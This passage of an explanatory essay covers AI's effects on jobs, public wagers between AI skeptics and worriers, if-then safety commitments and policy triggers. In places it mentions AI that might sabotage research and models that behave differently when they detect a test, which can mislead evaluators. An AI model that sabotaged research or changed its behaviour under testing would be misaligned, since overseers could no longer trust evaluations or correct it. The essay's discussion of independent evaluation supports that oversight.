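Critics objected as soon as the first edition appeared (Fortune, 2026). One rival explanation is that US interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and made employers cautious. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for an estimate of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Young people's employment in the most exposed group fell relative to the least exposed group by 17.9 percentage points without the adjustment and 17.8 with it. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods, so they may understate the effect of interest rates on office jobs.

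A correction after companies overhired during the pandemic does not seem to fully explain the decline. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Much of the decline also came too late to be a simple correction. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had erased the gain by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

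Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people now in their early twenties. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relative decline halves to about 9 points. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education could remove part of AI's own effect. The economists therefore treat the figures with and without the education adjustment as a range.

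The summary of the new edition, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), adds that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how the analysis is set up. It does not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

### The mix of occupations

Yale University's Budget Lab looks for a broader change, in how the whole US workforce is distributed among occupations. It uses the government's monthly household survey and a measure called the dissimilarity index:

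D = ½ × the sum of |share now − share before| over all occupations.

Suppose clerks fall from 20% of workers to 17%, nurses rise from 10% to 13%, and nothing else changes. D is then half of 3 + 3, or 3%, the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. In the first edition of its analysis, from October 2025, the Budget Lab compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with earlier periods. The mix had changed only about one percentage point more than in the early years of the internet, and part of that change had begun before ChatGPT.

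In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs at greatest risk. They found a broadly stable labor market instead. The Budget Lab's June 2026 assessment still found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

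### Danish workers who use chatbots and those who don't

Exposure is only a guess at who uses AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured use more directly by surveying workers, and linked the answers to Danish government records of pay and hours. Their main survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and teachers.

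They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change among adopters − change among non-adopters.

Subtracting earlier pay differences matters because adopters may have been better paid all along. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar people who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, and the difference did not grow afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or recorded hours in the first two years. They found no effect even among daily users or people who said chatbots saved them over an hour a day.

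Jobs for young people had declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce their share of early-career workers more than others did. The estimate ruled out an extra reduction of more than about a third of a percentage point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, adoption could explain a fall of at most about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) in the overall share, which is less than a quarter of the actual fall of about 0.6 points.

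This is strong evidence against blaming the early decline on firms that had adopted chatbots. But the records end in December 2024, and AI agents have improved greatly since. The method also cannot detect an effect that is the same for adopters and non-adopters. If employers everywhere stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, the difference between the two groups would be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the decline.

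### Why the answers differ

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Yale Budget Lab | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | US payroll records | US household survey | Danish survey and government records |
| Newest data or edition | Data through June 2026 | June 2026 edition | Data through December 2024 |
| Comparison | More and less exposed jobs, by age | Occupations over time and by AI use | Adopters and non-adopters |
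| Main result | 19% shortfall for ages 22–25 in exposed jobs | No clear relationship with AI use | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% |

The two American results can both be right. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, so young workers in those groups were less than 6% of all employees in the sample. A 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by only about 1%, even if nobody else took their place. A change that small matters a great deal to people looking for a first job, but it is hard to see in national totals.

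The payroll sample includes few firms with fewer than ten employees and overrepresents workers in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data but 2 points in the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey, where it was not statistically significant. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services. Their results differed most for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau had changed how it weights its survey.

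### Two figures for call centers

Customer support should be one of the first places where AI replaces people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted it would be "totally gone". Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts that prediction with growing employment in the Philippines.

The global figures look worse. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The workforce data firm examined 70 quarters since 2009, and headcount fell from a year earlier only in the last eight. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call center employment grew at about the same pace as other office work until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or shrank while the other work kept growing.

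Contact centers and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7%, and now employ 1.68 million, according to the industry's own association. These figures cover one country in one year. Business process firms also do work such as bookkeeping and health care administration, so not all the new jobs involve answering calls.

These figures are compatible, and AI could have contributed to both. Suppose an American company closes a call center with 100 employees, gives 40% of the work to a chatbot and sends the rest to 60 new employees in Manila. Global employment falls by 40 and Philippine employment rises by 60. AI may even encourage offshoring. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) in May that countries can trade labor more easily when software helps with language.

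Growth in the Philippines also doesn't rule out that AI has replaced some workers there, because the industry might have grown faster without it. The Straits Times cites a study in which AI helped support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. At that rate, a company needs about 13% fewer people for the same number of problems (1/1.15 = 0.87), and employment holds steady only if customers bring 15% more problems. A future decline would also be hard to attribute to AI, because US politicians are considering measures to keep call center work from moving abroad.

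The global decline is evidence that AI is spreading in work it is well suited to. But a fall of 5.3% in more than two years is far from "totally gone", so a skeptic can see it as part of a slow transition.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give, which sometimes include AI. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October, and 692,510 from January through November, down 41% from the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts and 142,393 of the 11-month total, according to 中财网's Chinese summary of the figures, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

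AI's share of announced job cuts rose from about 5% in the first 11 months of 2025 to 21% this year. The share rose partly because other cuts fell, especially government cuts, which were down 92%. If total cuts had stayed at last year's level, AI's share would be about 12%.

The monthly figures are also erratic. Employers blamed AI for more than 16 times as many cuts in November as in October, though AI's ability to replace people cannot have grown that much in a month. A few large announcements can produce such a jump, and some cover cuts planned over several years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The totals are small compared with ordinary turnover. US employers laid off or dismissed around 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2025.

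Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Investors may be happier to hear about automation than about weak sales or past overhiring. A company may also cut staff to pay for its AI spending, or because it expects AI to do work that AI cannot do yet. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that labor data did not support employers' explanations. Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast advised that a layoff plan should name the work that AI will change. An indicator could likewise count only cuts where the employer had named that work and AI was already doing it.

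Other companies have reasons to say less about AI's role in layoffs, since blaming AI can anger employees, customers and politicians, and "restructuring" is a safer word. In March 2025, New York State added an automation checkbox to the form employers use to give notice of large layoffs. None of the companies that filed in the first months ticked it.

Even if employers reported honestly, the count of layoffs attributed to AI would miss much of the change, because a company that stops hiring junior workers has no layoffs to announce. The payroll data suggest that employers have adjusted mainly in this way so far. The count is easy to observe but also easy to manipulate, and neither skeptics nor worriers have much reason to trust it.

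### What each side expects

Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He also imagined an economy that grew by 10% a year while a fifth of people had no work. Amodei counts as a worrier here because he has put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25%.

*AI 2027* describes milder effects in the present. In its late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others. The market for junior programmers is in turmoil, but people who know how to manage teams of AI systems earn a great deal. The largest economic changes come only after AI has surpassed human researchers. Falling employment among young people in jobs exposed to AI and an unemployment rate of 4.1% both fit this scenario well.

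Both also fit the slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their *AI as Normal Technology* also predicts that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. The Danish survey gives that prediction some early support, since about 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved checking AI's output or making sure people used it properly. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects even less change. He predicts that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year, or less than 0.7% over ten years, to the growth of total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that more labor and capital cannot explain.

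Skeptics and worriers are vaguest about wages. If AI mostly assists people, pay should rise with productivity, though perhaps slowly. If it mostly replaces them, pay in exposed jobs should fall behind even as output grows. Inflation makes these effects harder to see. US consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October, so a worker whose pay rose by 3% saw their real pay fall.

These forecasts imply that some patterns would be much more informative than others.

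| Pattern by 2030 | Whose view it counts against |
|---|---|
| Unemployment stays near 4% and productivity grows at its usual rate of about 2% a year | Amodei's, and that of the *AI 2027* team if AI has already surpassed human researchers |
| Experienced workers in many industries lose jobs or pay while productivity grows several times as fast as usual | Narayanan and Kapoor's, and Acemoglu's |
| Productivity grows much faster but employment and pay hold up | Acemoglu's, and Amodei's on jobs |
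| Young people's employment in exposed jobs keeps falling and little else changes | Nobody's |
| Unemployment rises but productivity does not | Nobody's, since an ordinary recession looks much the same |

Amodei's forecast will be the easiest to check. For it to come true, unemployment would have to rise by at least 5.9 percentage points from its October level by May 2030. US unemployment rose by about five points in less than two years during the financial crisis that began in 2007, so people would also have to show that AI caused the rise.

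The *AI 2027* team's view is harder to test this way. The team now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers during 2027. Ordinary employment figures for 2028 would not refute this forecast, and slow productivity growth would be only weak evidence against it, because companies might take longer to adopt such systems. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that earlier technologies, including computers, required years of training and reorganization before their benefits appeared in the statistics. The *AI 2027* team also agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that people would probably still do most jobs in early 2029.

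A government can act on these numbers without settling whether skeptics or worriers are right about catastrophe. It could, for example, extend unemployment benefits once the unemployment rate passes an agreed level, whatever the cause.

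## Measures agreed in advance in wagers and policy triggers

A law that extends unemployment benefits when unemployment reaches a set rate fixes both the measure and the response before anyone knows the result. People who disagree about AI have done something similar with wagers, and AI companies have done it with their safety policies. Skeptics and worriers have both explained away capability scores, and committing to a measure early makes that harder. But older disputes about natural resources and the climate show that much can still go wrong after people commit.

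### Metal prices and temperature records

In 1980, the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted famines as the population grew, that natural resources would not become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and made an imaginary purchase of $200 of each metal. If the $1,000 basket cost more in September 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

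Ehrlich did not change his mind, and later work suggests that he had little reason to. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski repeated the calculation for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that he would have won a little over 60% of the time. Metal prices rise and fall with wars, recessions and new mines, so a decade of prices is easy to verify but weak evidence about scarcity.

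In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and the amount of cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. He said betting on their list was like betting on the condition of the running track instead of the athletes' times. Skeptics of AI risk object to capability scores for much the same reason.

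The physicist Richard Muller doubted the existing records of global warming, so he started the Berkeley Earth project to recalculate land temperatures. Anthony Watts, a former television weatherman who ran a blog popular among climate skeptics, believed that badly placed weather stations had exaggerated the warming. In March 2011, he wrote that he would accept whatever the project found, "even if it proves my premise wrong". That October, the team reported that land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s and that badly placed stations made no real difference. Watts objected that the team had analyzed 60 years of data when his station survey was valid for only 30, and that it had announced its results before peer review.

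Muller, who had chosen the method himself, changed his mind and said so in the *New York Times* in 2012. Watts had promised to accept a result without first agreeing on the period or the procedure, which left him free to dispute both.

### Wagers on what AI can do

*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Barnett and Besiroglu, April 2022) challenged a blog post that gave AI a better than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. It listed seven milestones: four test scores, an enormous training run, a robot that could reliably handle dishes, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Barnett and Besiroglu bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. Three years after the offer, AI had passed the tests but had not met the robot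 and car milestones.

Barnett and Besiroglu also offered a version that ran to 2030, in which the other side would risk $3 to win $1, a good bet only for someone more than 75% sure of winning. Critics pointed out that someone who believed the original post's 30% could turn it down without contradicting themselves. The two replied that their milestones fell far short of dangerous AI, so anyone who expected dangerous AI soon should find them very likely.

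Barnett had changed his mind about the pace of progress and was soon betting on the other side. After ChatGPT got a D on Bryan Caplan's labor economics midterm, Caplan bet Barnett that no AI would earn A's on five of six of his exams by January 2029. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies deliver much less than promised. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, which was an A. Caplan admitted in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that past experience with technology had misled him. He did not concede, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

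In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Besiroglu, who had himself changed sides, that AI would not soon write mathematics papers good enough for a prestigious journal. By August 2026, Litt had conceded the bet and changed his mind, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

The best-known wager of this kind, which is still open, is between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they published on December 30, 2024, lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-caliber discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage should accept those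 terms only if he is at least 91% sure of winning (20/22). For him to win, AI can fail at most two tasks, so it must manage at least one of a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and the Nobel-caliber discovery, each with little or no human involvement.

Both men accept that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Such a result would not settle how dangerous AI is, but they disagree less about this than their bet suggests. Marcus also worries about rapid progress if research on aligning AI with human values does not keep up.

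A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide the outcome, and its hardest question may be how much human help to allow. Marcus wrote in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and that perhaps none had solved any. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but argues that AI could not have reached it alone, since Alpöge guided the work for months. If the judges agree, the proof will not count as a discovery made with little or no human involvement.

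By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent worrier, calls the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI and says that people had named it as such over three decades, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He reasons that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test, including improving AI. The sign was public in advance, and forecasters had not expected it until 2035. But skeptics had never agreed that it would be a sign of danger, so they had no prior commitment to honor.

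### Wagers on what AI does to the economy

Caplan expected to lose the exam bet, but in July 2023 he made another with Barnett, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*. He bet $2,000 against Barnett's $500 that world output will not rise 30% above its previous peak in any single year before 2043. Both sums will grow with the US stock market, because $2,000 would be trivial in a world that rich. Although GPT-4's exam result had changed his view of what AI can do, Caplan still expects shortages, building permits and politics to limit its effect on the economy, however clever it becomes.

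In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a wager with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output is at least four times its 2024 level in any year through 2044, or at most half that level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling output in 20 years requires average growth of about 7.2% a year, whereas 3% growth would not double it. The bet covers both extremes because Karnofsky expects a dramatic change but does not know whether it will be good or bad. Caplan is the sole judge, which works only because Karnofsky trusts him.

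*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) relies much less on trust. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, US output per person, adjusted for inflation, will rise within about a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 that it won't. At those odds, the first side comes out ahead on average only if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

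The terms specify the official data series and count only humans as people. They also set which estimate to use if the result is close and provide for a neutral arbiter in a dispute. Measuring growth from the previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If output fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by nearly 18% but would only match its earlier peak.

Even this wager might not bring skeptics and worriers closer. The participants in the 2023 study disagreed about whether very fast growth would be a good or a bad sign for the risk of catastrophe. The winners also would not have to show that AI caused the growth.

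It is harder to rule out causes other than AI when a wager covers many statistics. In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander that the US economy would remain basically normal until February 2029. For deBoer to win, every condition would have to hold, including unemployment of no more than 18%. The LessWrong post *zeshen's shortform* lists other conditions on wages and inequality, such as the richest 1% receiving less than 35% of income. Some people complained that 18% was too high to be a real test. DeBoer answered that unemployment had reached about 15% during the pandemic, which had nothing to do with AI.

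Another condition was that no official occupational category would lose half its jobs. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling thought this rash because a tiny category could halve for ordinary reasons. If there are 800 categories and each independently has a 0.1% chance of halving, the chance that at least one halves is about 55%. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning overall, but expected many or all of deBoer's conditions to fail within six to eight years. Alexander does not appear to have accepted the bet.

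| Wager | What decides it | Mainly about | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu's offer | Seven milestones by 2026 | Capability | Both conceded in 2023 |
| Litt and Besiroglu | Quality of AI's mathematics papers | Capability | Litt has conceded |
| Caplan and Barnett, exams | Exam grades by January 2029 | Capability | Caplan said in 2023 that he would probably lose |
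| Marcus and Brundage | Ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Capability | Open |
| MacAskill's side and Moll's side | US output per person by the end of 2033 | Consequences | Open |
| Caplan and Barnett, growth | World output by 2043 | Consequences | Open |
| Caplan and Karnofsky | World output by the end of 2044 | Consequences | Open |

The people who expected less from AI lost both of the wagers that have ended, and Barnett and Litt changed their minds about AI's abilities. The wagers on consequences could take 7 to 18 years to settle, which is too late to be useful to anyone who fears a catastrophe this decade.

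A few people have bet on catastrophe itself, although nobody would be alive to collect if it happened. Caplan solved this in 2017 by paying Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet that runs to the end of 2027. The only result anyone could observe from such bets is that the skeptic was right. Caplan's terms also amount to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so whether they suit the borrower depends partly on the interest rate a bank would charge.

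### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a test shows a certain dangerous capability, it will delay the model until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky described the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Skeptics can give up little by accepting such a promise, since they doubt that the company will ever have to keep it.

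Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction. It had not established that the model could. A rule that takes effect when a company cannot show that a model is safe gives earlier warning than one that requires proof of danger, but it will cause more false alarms.

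A company that makes a safety promise can usually change it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training models when it could not guarantee adequate safeguards, arguing that it would achieve little by stopping while its rivals continued.

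Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposes a commitment for automated research. He considers AI very dangerous once it triples the pace of a company's software progress compared with 2020–2023, so he sets the trigger at a doubling. For example, a company that used to halve the computing power it needed for training every year would have taken three years to cut it eightfold. If it did so in 18 months, plausibly because of AI, it would have to pause until it had security that could stop a foreign government from stealing the model, controls on AI that might sabotage the research, and an outside body to approve major decisions.

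Progress might jump past the trigger too quickly for it to work, so Davidson adds a test of whether AI can do research tasks on its own. He also worries that a company could interpret its policy in whatever way let it advance fastest. He therefore proposes that the company set a speed limit in advance, with an exception if a less cautious competitor is about to overtake it.

Nobody adopted this rule, but METR's and Cotra's estimates of the speedup at Anthropic suggest that it might have taken effect in the autumn of 2026. METR, however, compared recent progress with a period that began in March 2024, not with 2020–2023. As with the metal prices, the choice of period could decide the result, so a usable policy has to specify the period before anyone sees the data.

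### Automatic responses to economic data

Governments already have triggers for recessions. American states pay extra weeks of unemployment benefits once their unemployment figures pass levels set by law. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to households whenever the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. From a low of 4.1%, the payments would start at 4.6%. Amodei has warned of unemployment of at least 10%, and deBoer would have conceded only if it rose above 18%.

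A lower threshold triggers help earlier but causes more false alarms. Unemployment passed Sahm's threshold in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed. Sending households the payments tied to that threshold would still have been tolerable, because more people were out of work. The same signal would be a poor reason to stop a company's research, because most rises in unemployment have nothing to do with that research.

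*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies agree in advance to give away part of their profits from AI if those profits ever become enormous, for instance more than 1% of world output. The promise would cost a company almost nothing if the skeptics were right about AI's economic effects, but it would not make AI any safer.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

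In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. These companies would have to assess the risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to work inside them. The government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

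The power to block training would depend on a finding of risk, which skeptics and worriers might dispute. The waiting period would avoid that dispute because it would apply whatever the tests showed. People would only have to agree on what makes a model "much stronger". If a company built four such models in a row, the waits would add about 8 to 12 months. That would be a minor delay if change takes decades, but it could double the length of the crucial year in *AI 2027*.

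David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. His concern is reasonable because audits and delays can hurt a small company more than a leading company with money and a large staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had also backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. But a company can profit from a rule that the public needs, so the charge does not show that the plan is wrong.

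Lawmakers can reduce the advantage by requiring less of small developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two Republican members of Congress introduced in July with Democratic support, would vary its requirements by company size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would face independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk.

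### Whether to wait for evidence

Narayanan opposes burdensome restrictions without a continuous, real-world measure of the danger. In a discussion with Cotra, he compared the argument for such restrictions to the argument for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow, though only in structure, not in plausibility. He also thought governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they limited people's freedom because of speculative risks. California's SB 1047 was a relatively weak bill, yet powerful companies and scholars who objected on principle had united against it. He objected far less to paying for research.

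Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell respond to this kind of caution in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argue that a high standard of evidence favors inaction, and point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by calling for more proof. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems. Casper and his colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and disclose risks. Narayanan also supports transparency, so the two sides disagree less about this first step than about what should follow.

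A trigger is a compromise between acting now and never acting. To see what each side gives up by accepting one, take the worrier and skeptic from the first section, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 0.1%. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 500. Suppose also that a warning sign appears in time in 50% of cases where catastrophe is coming and in 5% of cases where it isn't. The table gives the expected benefit of each policy, minus its cost.

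| | Act now | Act only after the sign | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | −0.5 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Worrier | +99 | +50 | 0 |

The skeptic opposes acting now but supports the trigger. The worrier also prefers the trigger to nothing, but would give up about half the benefit of acting now, because half of the catastrophes would come without a timely sign. If the sign appeared in time for only 10% of catastrophes, the trigger would be worth about 10 to the worrier and nothing to the skeptic. Its value therefore depends heavily on how much warning there will be, which Cotra and Narayanan disagree about.

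The numbers don't include the loss of legitimacy that worries Narayanan. If an unnecessary restriction made voters reject every later one, acting early would do much more than 1 unit of harm. Waiting also carries a risk that the numbers don't include, since a government that has never tested or inspected AI companies may be unable to act quickly when the sign appears.

### Gaming a measure that has consequences

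When a measure triggers something expensive, the people who would pay have a reason to influence the measurement. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that recognized the official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between test and road emissions by measuring emissions while the cars were being driven.

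An AI company could game a trigger without openly cheating. It could test a model with poor tools, or stop improving its prompts once the score was safely below the threshold. It could also choose the most convenient reading of an uncertain result. METR's central estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was just below 2, but its uncertainty interval extended well above 2. A trigger set at 2 would take effect if the rule used the top of the interval, but not if it used the central estimate. Companies should have to commit to one or the other in advance.

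Independent measurement can reduce gaming, but it matters who picks and pays the measurer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who checked their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year randomized trial of an alternative. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

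AI evaluation is still closer to the old system in Gujarat, since companies such as OpenAI choose their embedded assessors and agree on what they may examine. A law could assign evaluators, pay them from a levy on all large developers, and let them choose the tests and run them without notice on dates they pick. Evaluators would also need records of how models behave in ordinary use, because a model can behave differently when it detects a test, which can mislead even an honest evaluator.
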